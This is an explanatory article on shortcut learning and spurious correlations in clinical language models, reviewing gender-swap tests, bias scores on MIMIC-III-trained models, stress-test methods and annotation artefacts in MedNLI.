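# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in clinical language models

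## Clinical text models and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning is the tendency of machine-learning models to get right answers from cues that only happen to accompany those answers in the training data. It affects language models that process clinical notes, the free text in which clinicians describe a patient, such as an admission note or a discharge summary. A model may seem to recognise a disease when it is responding to a stock phrase, the patient's gender or the writing habits of one hospital. Ordinary tests do not expose this because the test notes contain the same cues. The model fails later, on patients for whom the cue and the disease no longer occur together.

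Clinical notes contain much that the coded parts of a health record leave out, which makes them useful for machine learning. However, privacy rules restrict access to them, and people have to label them by hand for each new task. Spasic and Nenadic (2020), in *Clinical Text Data in Machine Learning*, reviewed 110 studies and found that most trained their models on hundreds or thousands of documents, usually from the researchers' own institution. Since the structure and style of notes vary considerably between institutions, a model trained on one hospital's notes has little chance to learn which features are specific to that hospital.

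### Four tasks and two kinds of model

Outcome prediction estimates what will happen to a patient from an early note. In *What Do You See in this Patient?* (van Aken, Herrmann and Löser, 2021), models predicted discharge diagnoses and in-hospital death from 48,745 admission notes. Fact extraction turns information already in the note into a label. For example, a model should turn "denies drug use" into the drug status "none". In natural language inference, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Question answering ranges from yes-or-no questions about a single note to exam questions about a short case description, or vignette. Exam writers leave out most of the irrelevant detail found in clinical notes, so results on vignettes bear less directly on hospital text.

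In extraction, the note determines the correct answer, so any cue other than the relevant statement is suspect. Shortcuts are harder to identify in outcome prediction because age, gender and past illness are all probabilistic evidence, and deciding which of them a model should use and how heavily takes medical judgement.

Much of the older evidence concerns BERT-type models, named after a language model that Google released in 2018. They typically have fewer than a billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. Such a model first learns to fill in words hidden from a large body of unlabelled text (pretraining), then trains on labelled examples of one task (fine-tuning). The three models that van Aken and colleagues compared share this design and differ only in their pretraining. BioBERT is BERT with extra pretraining on biomedical articles, CORe is BioBERT with a further stage on clinical notes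 and case studies, and PubMedBERT learned from biomedical articles alone.

Large language models have billions of parameters and often need no training for a specific task. The user describes the task in a prompt, either alone (zero-shot prompting) or with a few worked examples (in-context learning). In *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tried both methods, as well as fine-tuning, to extract drug use from clinical notes. The choice of method affects where researchers look for the origin of a shortcut. If the model was fine-tuned, they can search the labelled notes it was trained on for cues that track the label. Zero-shot prompting uses no labelled notes, so the association must come from earlier training on text that the hospital has probably never seen.

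### MIMIC-III and SHAC

Much of the evidence comes from one database, MIMIC-III. *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016) describes its de-identified records of 38,597 adults treated in intensive care at a single Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Researchers must take a course on human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement to gain access. The adults' median age was 65.8, and 11.5% of adult admissions ended in death. A model trained on these notes has therefore learned from what one hospital's staff wrote about very ill and mostly older people. The successor database, MIMIC-IV, covers about 365,000 people, all from the same hospital, according to *M3*, an article on querying such data with language models.

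The Social History Annotation Corpus (SHAC) consists of social history sections, the part of a clinical note that covers drinking, smoking, drugs, work and home life. Four medical students labelled the corpus, marking use of each substance as "none", "current" or "past" (Lybarger, Ostendorf and Yetisgen, *Annotating Social Determinants of Health Using Active Learning*, 2020). The released version has 4,405 sections, 1,877 from MIMIC-III and 2,528 from the University of Washington (Lybarger, Yetisgen and Uzuner, *The 2022 n2c2/UW Shared Task on Extracting Social Determinants of Health*, 2023). The 2020 paper gave a total of 4,480, and *Using reasoning LLMs to extract SDOH events from clinical notes* (2026), which tests newer models on SHAC, still uses that figure.

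Alcohol, tobacco and drug use are probably more strongly correlated in SHAC's training sections than in the hospitals' notes at large, and a model could use that correlation as a shortcut. Drug use and homelessness are rare in a random sample, so the builders used an algorithm to choose 71% of the training sections, favouring varied examples whose labels it could not predict with confidence. They drew the test sections at random. The selection gave models more rare cases to learn from, but it also raised the share of patients who use several substances.

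### Shortcuts and the tests that miss them

A spurious correlation is an association between a cue and the label that holds in the training data but not where the model will be used. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a correlation instead of doing the intended task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the standard definition of shortcuts as rules that do well on the usual benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions.

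The usual benchmark is a held-out test. Researchers set aside a random portion of their data, train on the rest and score the model on the portion it has not seen. Random splitting makes the test notes resemble the training notes, cues included. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this condition as

P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y),

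where X is the input, Y is the label and P is their joint distribution. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets later, so that the equation no longer holds.

A held-out test can fail to reveal that a model relies on a shortcut, as an invented example shows. Suppose 200 of 1,000 test notes concern patients with heart failure, and the phrase "referred to heart clinic" appears in 180 of those notes and in 40 of the other 800. A model that has learned to predict heart failure whenever the phrase appears classifies 180 + 760 = 940 notes correctly, for an accuracy of 94%, and finds 90% of the cases. Suppose a hospital then runs the model on 1,000 notes written before any referral, again with 200 cases. The phrase never appears in these notes, so the model labels them all negative. Its accuracy is still 80%, but it finds none of the cases.

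Accuracy hides most of that collapse, because most of the patients do not have the disease. Three other measures recur in this field:

- The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the model calls positive: FP / (FP + TN), with FP for false positives and TN for true negatives.
- AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random true case gets a higher score than a random negative one, ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.
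- AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) averages precision, the share of positive calls that are right, over all levels of recall, the share of cases found. Guessing gives roughly the share of true cases in the data.

| Measure | Held-out notes | Notes before referral |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 80% |
| Recall (cases found) | 90% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 5% | 0% |
| AUROC | 0.925 | 0.5 |
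| AUPRC | 0.76 | 0.2 |

Sakib and colleagues had a good reason to make the false positive rate their main measure for drug use, since a wrong entry can stigmatise a patient. But a model that never predicts drug use has a false positive rate of zero, so recall needs to be reported too. AUPRC is hard to compare across datasets because the score expected from random guessing depends on how common the condition is. *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification* (2023) reports that 371 of the 1,877 sections in the MIMIC-III part of SHAC record current or past drug use, so guessing would score about 0.2. For a condition that one patient in a hundred has, guessing would score 0.01.

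Ordinary training does not discourage a model from using the phrase. Training lowers the average error on the labelled notes, and a label records only whether the patient had heart failure, not which words should count as evidence. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that models tend to rely on whichever cue is simpler to learn or less noisy. A fixed phrase is both simpler and less noisy than a scattered set of symptoms. If using the symptoms would give an equal held-out score, chance may determine which rule the model learns (underspecification). If the phrase predicts better, the most accurate model has to use it (structural failure).

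### The same cue can be legitimate

If a hospital wants a list of patients already under the heart clinic, a model should look for the phrase "referred to heart clinic". This fits the definition in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, which counts a correlation as spurious for a given task only when the intended solution would not use the feature.

Gender is the case that matters most in practice. The review *Uncomplicated Urinary Tract Infections* reports that 37% to 60% of women have an uncomplicated urinary tract infection at some point in their lives, compared with 12% to 20% of men. Anatomy explains part of the difference. A model would be worse at estimating the risk of such an infection if it ignored gender. When van Aken and colleagues changed the patient to a man in admission notes, BioBERT's estimate for urinary tract disorders fell, and they judged the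 drop medically plausible.

Even this legitimate use has limits. The same review puts the incidence above age 65 at nearly the same level in both sexes, 11% in men and 14% in women, and about half the adults in MIMIC-III are that old. Lowering the estimated probability by the same amount for all men would be right on average over a lifetime, but it would be hard to defend for many of the patients in these models' training data.

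A patient's gender may affect their risk of a disease, but it cannot change whether a note documents that disease. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, whether discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases to be present. They gave the patient's gender in the prompt, once as male and once as female, and left the summary unchanged, so when the two answers differed, at least one was wrong. The answers differed for 35.1% of the summaries in the diabetes task, and across the 16 diseases the rate ranged from 9.7% for gout to 53.5% for hypertension. Some of these differences may not come from a learned link between gender and disease, because the summaries kept their original pronouns and one prompt in each pair presumably contradicted the text.

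### Three kinds of stress test

A stress test is an evaluation designed to check one required behaviour that a held-out test does not check. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) uses three kinds: scores by subgroup, scores on shifted data, and comparisons of matched pairs.

Scoring by subgroup needs no new data. In the heart-clinic example, one would separately score the 780 notes without the phrase. They include 20 cases, and the rule misses all of them. Sakib and colleagues compared subgroups in their 2025 study of drug use. Among patients with no recorded drug use, Llama-3.1-70B with zero-shot prompting wrongly reported drug use for 66% of those whose notes documented drinking and 29% of those whose notes did not. That gap is strong grounds for suspecting a shortcut, but notes about drinkers may differ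 from other notes in more than the mention of alcohol. When the researchers deleted the alcohol mentions, the 66% fell to 55%. The mentions therefore account for about 11 of the 37 points, and something else in the notes accounts for the rest.

Scoring on shifted data means testing the model on notes from another hospital, period or stage of care, as with the notes written before referral. Lybarger and colleagues ran such a test in a 2022 competition with 15 teams. Systems trained on the MIMIC-III part of SHAC reached at best an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.901 on further MIMIC-III sections and 0.774 on sections from the University of Washington. A shifted test can show that performance does not carry over without showing why. Here the change of hospital may not be the only cause, because roughly 70% of the Washington test sections came from the algorithm's selection,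 which favoured drug use and homelessness, and the systems did worse on such risk factors generally.

Matched pairs, which are two versions of a text that differ in one respect, come closest to isolating a cue. Deleting "referred to heart clinic" from the 180 heart failure notes that contain it would turn 180 right answers into wrong ones, and only the deletion could explain the change. A swap test applies the method to an attribute such as gender. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage by language models, swaps pronouns, phrases like "52-year-old male" and nouns like "wife" and "husband", and keeps all other medical content word for word.

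It is difficult to ensure that a swap leaves the clinical facts unchanged. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that rank emergency patients by urgency, contains 9,346 gender-swapped pairs and leaves 22 cases unpaired, including complaints related to pregnancy or the prostate. Other cases are less obvious, such as an exam question in *DiversityMedQA* (2024) that describes a 68-year-old man with flank pain and a dilated ureter. The swapped version makes the patient a woman. An enlarged prostate can block the flow of urine, so someone with medical knowledge has to confirm that the right answer is the same for both patients before a changed reply counts as an error. Van Aken and colleagues instead recorded only how much the predicted probabilities changed after a swap, and left the judgment of whether the change was warranted to medical knowledge.

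## Gendered associations in clinical language models

A BERT-type model can link gender with a disease during pretraining, before it receives any labelled examples. In pretraining, the model learns to fill in hidden words. For example, the training program might hide "man" in a sentence written like an admission note, "this is a 45 yo man with a history of HIV". The model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of being the hidden word. The program then calculates a loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to "man", and adjusts the model's parameters slightly to reduce this loss.

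Over many sentences this pulls p towards the frequency of the word in the notes. Suppose "man" fills the gap in a share q of the sentences about HIV and "woman" fills it in the rest. A model that predicts "man" with probability p has an average loss of

L(p) = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = q. If 65% of the HIV sentences describe men, then a model with only the word "HIV" to go on does best by predicting "man" with probability 0.65. The association also forms in the other direction, when the program hides "HIV" and leaves "man" in place as a clue. Large language models mostly learn to predict the next word instead of a hidden one, but their loss has the same form, so the argument carries over to them.

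The loss is the same whatever the reason for the 65%. HIV may be more common among men in the area, the hospital may admit more men, or its doctors may test men more often. A model trained on the notes cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### The log-probability bias score

The probability of "man" in such a sentence is a poor measure of the association, because a model trained on notes about more men than women may favour "man" whatever the disease. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, proposed a correction for general text. Applied to a disease, it has four steps:

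1. Write a template with one slot for a gender word and one for the condition, such as "___ has a history of ___".
2. Fill in the condition, hide the gender word and record the probability p_target that the model gives to "he".
3. Hide the condition as well and record the new probability of "he", p_prior.
4. Calculate log(p_target / p_prior), which is positive if naming the condition makes "he" more likely.

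Repeating this for "she" and subtracting gives the log-probability bias score:

score = log(p_target(he) / p_prior(he)) − log(p_target(she) / p_prior(she)).

A score of zero means that naming the condition leaves the odds between the two words unchanged.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2020) provided the early evidence on clinical text in *Hurtful Words*. They further trained SciBERT, a BERT-type model pretrained on scientific articles, on the notes in MIMIC-III. They then wrote fill-in-the-blank templates on eight topics in the shorthand of real notes, such as "this is a 45 yo ___ with a pmh (past medical history) of diabetes".

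The diabetes test used 3,600 templates. The mean of log(p_target / p_prior) was 0.205 for male words and −0.865 for female words, giving a bias score of 0.205 − (−0.865) = 1.07. With natural logarithms, naming diabetes multiplied the probability of a male word by about 1.23 and that of a female word by about 0.42, so the odds of a male word over a female one rose by a factor of 2.9. SciBERT, before the training on notes, had a score of −0.15, a small and statistically insignificant lean towards women.

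The table gives the same comparison for all eight topics. A positive score means a lean towards men. The last column shows the score a hypothetical model would get if it matched the patient counts exactly. Men made up 56.1% of the patients in the largest of the study's prediction datasets, and the share of men for HIV was 64.6%, so the HIV score in that column is log(0.646/0.561) − log(0.354/0.439) = 0.36.

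| Topic | Men among patients with the topic in their notes | Score before training on notes | Score after | Score from patient counts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | 64.6% | −0.19 | 1.86 | 0.36 |
| Diabetes | 56.3% | −0.15 | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| Hypertension | 55.8% | −0.02 | 0.84 | −0.01 |
| "Do not resuscitate" order | 51.9% | 0.04 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| Heart disease | 58.7% | −0.13 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
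| Addiction | 57.4% | −0.11 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| Mental illness | 48.4% | −0.25 | 0.35 | −0.31 |
| Painkillers | 56.9% | −0.83 | −0.18 | 0.03 |

Before the model was trained on clinical notes, two of the eight topics showed a significant difference between male and female words, and both leaned towards women. After the training, seven topics showed a significant difference, and all of them leaned towards men. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the model had learned the gender majority of the notes, but the counts only partly support this. HIV has the largest share of men and the highest score, as expected. However, diabetes has the second-highest score although its share of men is almost exactly average, and mental illness leans towards men although most of the patients were women.

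A general drift towards male words would explain this pattern better than seven separate links between a disease and a gender. Dividing by p_prior is supposed to cancel such a drift, but it may do so incompletely because p_prior comes from a sentence with two gaps, which gives the model less context. Alternatively, men's notes may mention these conditions more often per patient, which a count of patients would miss. Either way, the score is good evidence that training on hospital notes changed the model's gender associations, but it only roughly measures how strongly the model associates any one disease with men.

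### Recall gaps between women and men

Gendered associations in fill-in-the-blank sentences do not necessarily affect the predictions a hospital would use, so Zhang and colleagues also built 57 yes-or-no prediction tasks from MIMIC-III. One task was to predict death in hospital, 28 were to predict diagnoses from all of a patient's notes, and 28 were to predict the same diagnoses from the first note alone. The diagnosis labels came from billing codes. The researchers kept the BERT model unchanged and fed its numerical summary of the notes into a small classifier, together with the patient's age and three severity scores.

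Their main measure was the recall gap, the difference in recall between two groups:

recall gap = TP₁ / (TP₁ + FN₁) − TP₂ / (TP₂ + FN₂),

where TP counts the cases found and FN the cases missed in each group. Recall differed significantly between women and men in 13 of the 57 tasks, and in 8 of the 13 it was higher for men.

At the usual 5% level, about three of 57 tests would be significant by chance. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard correction for this, and six gaps remained. The paper reports that 30% of these, or about two, favour men, so the finding that the models served men better is weak. The directions reported after correction are also doubtful. For gaps in how often the model made a positive prediction, the share favouring men rises from 36% of 25 tasks before correction to 67% of 23 after it, and removing two tasks cannot produce that change.

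Even a reliable recall gap would not prove a gender shortcut. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the women may have had more complicated combinations of illnesses, which would make any single disease harder to pick out. A classifier that did not use gender would then still miss more of the women. Gender was also far from the largest divide in the study. Before correction, recall differed significantly in 33 tasks between patients on Medicare (the US public insurance mainly for people over 65) and other patients.

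### Static and contextual embeddings

*Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories* (Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues, 2021) compared two models trained on MIMIC-III notes, BioWordVec and Clinical-BERT. BioWordVec uses a method older than BERT and gives each word a static embedding, a single list of numbers (a vector) that stays the same wherever the word appears. Clinical-BERT produces contextual embeddings, which change with the sentence.

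The researchers first extracted a gender direction g from pairs such as "he" and "she". They then measured how closely the vector w of each medical term lined up with that direction, using the cosine of the angle between the two:

direct bias = (1/N) Σ |cos(w, g)|,

where N is the number of terms. A value of zero means that the terms have no component along the gender direction. For 221 mental disorders the average was 0.08 in BioWordVec and 0.03 in Clinical-BERT. For 639 personality traits it was 0.05 against 0.03, and for 15 sexually transmitted diseases it was 0.04 in both.

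Sogancioglu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that context reduces bias. They argue that a static vector mixes all the uses of a word, including insults, while a contextual model can keep them apart. This is plausible, but the numbers support it only weakly, because cosines from two differently built sets of vectors are not on a common scale. Kurita and colleagues had also found that a cosine-based test detected no significant associations in ordinary BERT, while their fill-in score did. A low cosine in Clinical-BERT may therefore reflect the limits of the measure more than a lack of bias in the model.

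The two measures can link the same condition with opposite genders. In Clinical-BERT, schizophrenia lay slightly closer to women, with a signed cosine of 0.04. In the model of Zhang and colleagues, fill-in templates on mental illness, including schizophrenia, leaned towards men. Both are BERT models trained on notes from the same hospital.

### Swapping gender in admission notes

Swap tests avoid much of this difficulty because they measure a change in the prediction itself. Van Aken and colleagues made three versions of each of 9,829 admission notes that their three models had not trained on, describing the patient as female, male or transgender. They changed the opening description and every pronoun to match, and averaged each model's predicted risk of death over all the notes.

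| | PubMedBERT | CORe | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, diagnoses | 0.838 | 0.835 | 0.828 |
| AUROC, death in hospital | 0.843 | 0.840 | 0.826 |
| Mean predicted risk of death, female version | 0.335 | 0.239 | 0.119 |
| Mean predicted risk of death, male version | 0.333 | 0.245 | 0.121 |
| Mean predicted risk of death, transgender version | 0.326 | 0.229 | 0.117 |

Changing the patient from female to male barely changed the average predicted risk. PubMedBERT predicted slightly higher risk for the female versions, while CORe and BioBERT predicted slightly higher risk for the male versions. The word "transgender" lowered the estimate in all three models, by 0.008 in PubMedBERT, 0.013 in CORe and 0.003 in BioBERT compared with the mean of the female and male versions.

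The training data contained seven transgender patients. Van Aken and colleagues think the drop in estimated risk probably arose because most of them were relatively young. If so, the model is using a shortcut that gives older transgender patients lower risk estimates because of other patients' ages. Testing on held-out notes would almost never reveal this, because so few of the notes describe a transgender patient.

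These effects are small. Even CORe's drop is only about 5% of its usual estimate. However, the study reports only means over 9,829 notes, which could hide larger changes for individual patients that cancel out. The absolute sizes are also hard to compare across models, because PubMedBERT's average predicted risk of death is nearly three times BioBERT's for the same notes. For comparison, roughly one in nine adult admissions in MIMIC-III ended in death. AUROC does not reflect these differences in predicted risk, since it depends only on how a model ranks patients.

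The models differed more in their diagnoses. PubMedBERT's predictions changed more with the patient's gender than those of CORe or BioBERT. When the patient was described as transgender, PubMedBERT lowered the probability of most of the 24 most common diagnoses, with a few exceptions such as drug abuse and disturbed heart rhythm. It also had the highest AUROC on both tasks, by at most 0.017, so a hospital choosing among the three by AUROC would have picked the most gender-sensitive model.

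Age is a useful comparison because predictions should change with it. BioBERT's estimated risk of death hardly changed with the stated age until the patient was over 90. PubMedBERT's rose slightly after 60 and more steeply after 90. CORe's closely followed the death rates in the training data, including many of their chance peaks and dips. The models also predicted disturbed heart rhythm more often at 73 than at 74, presumably because they treat the two numbers as unrelated words. A swap test can therefore reveal that a model uses an attribute too little as well as too much.

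### Stating gender in the prompt

Against mean shifts of about one percentage point or less, the results of Sakib and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B look enormous. Their 2026 study counted changed answers instead of averaging probabilities. Over all 16 diseases, the answer changed in 25.1% of cases when the prompt gave the other gender, and the rate varied widely by disease:

| Disease | Summaries | Answers that changed |
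|---|---|---|
| Hypertension | 531 | 53.5% |
| Heart failure | 243 | 37.9% |
| Diabetes | 572 | 35.1% |
| Depression | 582 | 29.6% |
| Obesity | 554 | 24.7% |
| Asthma | 572 | 14.0% |
| Gout | 598 | 9.7% |

On a different task, deciding whether 288 patients met each of 13 criteria for entering a clinical trial, 37.2% of the answers changed. The study also used two other models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but reports these rates only for Llama. All three models are small by 2026 standards.

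These figures are harder to interpret because the researchers changed the gender only in the sentence "The patient is a [gender]", although the paper's abstract describes a swap inside the clinical notes. One prompt in each pair therefore probably contradicted the pronouns in the summary.

That contradiction could raise the rate. A human reader might suspect that someone had attached the wrong patient's record and be less willing to commit to an answer. A model that reacted similarly could answer "Questionable", which the prompt allowed in addition to "Yes" and "No", and a move from "Yes" to "Questionable" would count as a change. The rate would then partly measure how the model handles inconsistent information, not just any link it had learned between gender and hypertension.

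The contradiction could also lower the rate. The pronouns in the note still indicate the patient's original gender, so the added sentence only partly changes the apparent gender. A model with a strong gendered association might then react less than it would to a fully rewritten note. The paper does not show which effect is larger.

Sakib and colleagues report how often their correction method repaired different kinds of error, and those rates imply that about six in seven of the model's wrong answers became right when the same summary was paired with the other gender. If the contradiction between prompt and note caused these errors, they should be concentrated in the versions where the two disagree, whereas if a link between disease and gender caused them, they should be concentrated under one gender, whichever pronouns the note uses. The existing results could show which explanation fits,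 but the study does not break the errors down in this way. Future tests can avoid the contradiction by changing the gender throughout the text, as van Aken and colleagues did and as *Sense and Sensitivity* does even for online shorthand such as "28F".

### Separating gender effects from noise

Even when a note is fully rewritten, a changed answer may not be due to gender, because language models change some of their answers after almost any edit. To measure this effect, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, selected 919 exam vignettes in which gender was clinically irrelevant and swapped the gender words. For comparison, they reworded one sentence of each vignette without changing its meaning, altering a similar amount of text to the swap.

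In a model with 8 billion parameters, the gender swap changed 14.9% of the answers and the harmless rewording changed 14.1%, a difference well within chance. In a model with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%. That difference was statistically significant, but it was about 13 of 919 questions. Without the comparison to rewording, the effect of gender would have seemed much larger than it was. The same method found no gender effect beyond that of rewording on MedPerturb, an earlier medical benchmark.

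Yang and colleagues caution that a null result does not rule out a gender effect. Rewording a vignette may shift the emphasis of the case, which would inflate the baseline and hide a real effect. Counting changed answers can also miss a consistent shift in one direction. In a non-medical test with Qwen3-32B, making the subject of a biography female lowered the odds of the answer "professor" over "nurse" by roughly 40%. But it changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did, because the model was usually too confident for the shift to change its answer.

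The 25.1% for Llama 3.1 8B has no baseline of this kind. The 14.1% measured on the exam questions shouldn't be subtracted from it, because both the model and the texts differ. But harmless edits would probably have changed some of the answers. Part of the difference between gout and hypertension may reflect how unsure the model was about each disease, since edits change an unsure answer more easily. When Sakib and colleagues reworded their prompt but kept the task the same, the overall rate was 21.2%.

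In the best-known early study of a large commercial model, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024, *The Lancet Digital Health*) tested GPT-4 for racial and gender bias in clinical uses. According to Sakib and colleagues' summary, changing only the patient's gender or race affected GPT-4's ability to rank the correct diagnosis first in 37% of cases. This figure combines gender and race, so it does not measure the effect of gender alone.

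*EQUITRIAGE* reports gender-swap results for five newer models. Each model assigned emergency patients an urgency level from 1 to 5 based on short vignettes. The researchers built these vignettes from the coded fields of real records, so the results don't show how the models handle notes written by clinicians. The swap changed both the gender word and the patient's invented first name. Between 9.9% and 43.8% of the pairs received different urgency levels, and the researchers treated any rate above 5% as a sign of sensitivity to gender.

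The researchers measured noise directly only once in the audit, by running 500 vignettes through Gemini-3-Flash twice, and 0.4% of the answers changed. The "blind" condition gives a rough noise baseline for all five models. In this condition, the researchers removed the name, age and gender and replaced the pronouns with "they". The two vignettes in a pair should then be identical, and any difference between the answers should be noise.

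| Model | Pairs with different urgency, gender shown | Same, gender removed | Ratio of pairs in which the woman was rated less urgent to pairs in which the man was, gender shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

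Removing every sign of gender did not noticeably reduce the rate for DeepSeek, Mistral or Nemotron, and Nemotron's rate went up. The headline figure of 43.8% is therefore not evidence that Nemotron responds to gender. The baseline is imperfect, because a vignette without an age is harder to judge and may make a model less stable. Still, the 5% allowance for random variation was clearly too small for these three models.

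The last column is more informative, since noise should lower women's and men's urgency ratings equally often and give a ratio near 1. DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15 means that, of about 1,120 pairs with different answers, it rated the woman less urgent in about 765 and the man in about 355. The ratio fell to 1.00 in the blind condition, so the imbalance comes from the patient's identity. The difference of about 410 pairs is 4.4% of all pairs tested, and the same calculation for Gemini gives 1.7%. An earlier study of more than 150,000 emergency admissions in Bordeaux, which *EQUITRIAGE* cites, found an effect of similar size, with models giving the female version a less severe score about 2.1% more often.

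These gender leans do not have a single cause. When the researchers changed the gender word but kept the first name, DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.57, but Gemini's was 1.00. Gemini's lean appeared only when the name changed along with the gender, so a test that swaps only pronouns would have missed it.

### When a shift is medically right

Some of these shifts may be medically justified, such as BioBERT's lower estimate of urinary tract disorders for men. The studies differ in how, and how well, they address this objection.

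Several studies leave the cases in which a patient's sex is most clinically relevant out of their comparisons. *EQUITRIAGE* left its sex-linked cases unpaired, and *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) removed any case that mentions an organ specific to one gender. For *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026), clinicians instead wrote new vignettes in which the patient's sex should make no difference to the first steps of diagnosis, and checked them against standard texts and guidelines. The study then asked four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to assign a sex to the patient. A second experiment allowed them to abstain, which is the only well-founded answer for these vignettes.

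Exclusion deals with diseases that only one gender can have, but it does less for common conditions where the risk differs by degree. *EQUITRIAGE* cites research finding that women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died in hospital at more than twice the rate of men the same age. A model that rated a young woman with chest pain as more urgent than a young man might therefore be right. DeepSeek tends overall to rate men as more urgent, so this difference in death rates cannot justify its tendency.

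Sakib and colleagues rely on their choice of task, since a patient's gender cannot change what a discharge summary documents. This is a strong reply, though their prompt weakens it a little by asking the model to consider "implicit clinical indicators" as well as explicit mentions. When a summary is unclear, a difference in prevalence could then count as weak evidence. But prevalence cannot justify the result for hypertension, the disease with the highest rate, because it is about equally common in women and men, according to the US survey data that Zhang and colleagues cite.

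Zhang and colleagues accept that a significant bias score is not necessarily a fault, and they compare their scores with known prevalence where they can. They give hypertension as an example of an association that exceeds the real difference in prevalence. Sogancioglu and colleagues make this comparison a rule, calling an association accurate if medical statistics support it, as with breast cancer and women, and conflicting if the statistics do not.

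Their treatment of depression shows a problem with that rule. Clinical-BERT placed depression closer to men, which they count as conflicting because more women than men receive the diagnosis. Elsewhere they argue that women's higher rates of diagnosed mental illness reflect social habits more than true prevalence, so an association with women would also be conflicting. By that reasoning, a model that associated depression with either gender would be inaccurate. The problem is general, because the statistics used to judge whether an association is accurate come from the same medical practice that produced the notes.

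Van Aken and colleagues leave medical experts to judge whether a shift in predictions with the patient's gender is acceptable, but they leave open how large the shift should be. They report that diagnoses differed between the gender groups about ten times as much in the training data as in the models' predictions. This does not mean that the models made too little use of gender, because a correct shift should be smaller than the raw difference between women and men. Once a note describes narrowed coronary arteries, for example, the patient's gender adds little to the probability of heart disease. How much smaller the shift should be depends on the disease and on what else the note contains, and an expert would need to know both before approving it.

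The objection has very little support in the case of transgender patients. Seven training cases are too few to establish a lower risk of death. The suggested explanation is that these patients were young, but each test note already stated the patient's age, so a model that used age properly would have had no reason to lower its estimate because a patient was transgender.

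## Dataset shortcuts in wording, labels and copied text

A link between gender and disease can build up over thousands of ordinary notes. Other shortcuts come from how people assembled a particular dataset, and testing on held-out examples from that dataset doesn't reveal them. Someone writing examples for a dataset may use different words for different labels. Notes on patients who share one trait, such as drinking, may also be alike in other ways. Whoever wrote a text used to predict an outcome may already have known that outcome.

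### Writing habits in MedNLI

MedNLI is a dataset for natural language inference on clinical text. Each premise is a line from the past medical history in a MIMIC-III note. For each premise, physicians wrote three hypotheses: one that is definitely true given the premise (entailment), one that may be true (neutral) and one that is definitely false (contradiction). A model receives a premise and one of its hypotheses and has to name the relation between them. The dataset has 14,049 such pairs, 1,422 of them in the test set.

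A hypothesis should not reveal its label, because the same sentence, such as "The patient has diabetes", can follow from one patient's history and contradict another's. Herlihy and Rudinger (2021), in *MedNLI Is Not Immune*, removed the premises and trained fastText, a simple classifier that averages numerical vectors for the words in a text, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 62.6% of the test hypotheses correctly, against 33.3% for guessing. The paper that introduced MedNLI had already reported a similar 61.9%, but had not identified the wording behind it.

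The cause is a set of annotation artefacts, wording patterns left by the people who wrote or labelled a dataset that give away the label. To find them, Herlihy and Rudinger calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log₂ [ p(word, label) / (p(word) × p(label)) ].

The numerator is how often the word and the label occur together, and the denominator is how often they would if they were unrelated. A PMI of zero means the word carries no information about the label. MedNLI's three labels are equally common, so a word that occurs 30 times, 24 of them in contradictions, has a PMI of log₂(0.8 / 0.333) = 1.26. A word that occurs under only one label has the maximum PMI, log₂ 3 = 1.58.

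A rare word can reach that maximum by chance. Herlihy and Rudinger therefore ignored words with fewer than five occurrences and added 50 to every count. The counts 24, 3 and 3 become 74, 53 and 53, and the PMI falls to 0.30. A word that occurs five times, always under the same label, gets only 0.09, so the ranking favours words backed by more evidence.

They also joined medical phrases into single units before counting. Of the 15 units with the highest PMI for contradiction, eight contain "normal", as in "normal heart rhythm", and three begin with "no". The top units for neutral include smoking, obesity and brain injury, and those for entailment include "possible" and "high risk". Each of these units appears in at most 0.42% of the hypotheses with its label, but a word like "normal" is more common than that figure suggests because its occurrences are split across several units.

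Herlihy and Rudinger then included the premises again and tested for three habits that could produce these patterns. If a habit were unrelated to the label, each label would account for about a third of the pairs that fit the habit.

| Habit | Example | Most common label | Share of fitting pairs with that label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more general term | The premise names clindamycin, the hypothesis an antibiotic | Entailment | 45.2% |
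| A probable cause | The premise describes confusion, the hypothesis a drug overdose | Neutral | 57.8% |
| "Everything is fine" | The premise describes a disease, the hypothesis a normal finding | Contradiction | 83.8% |

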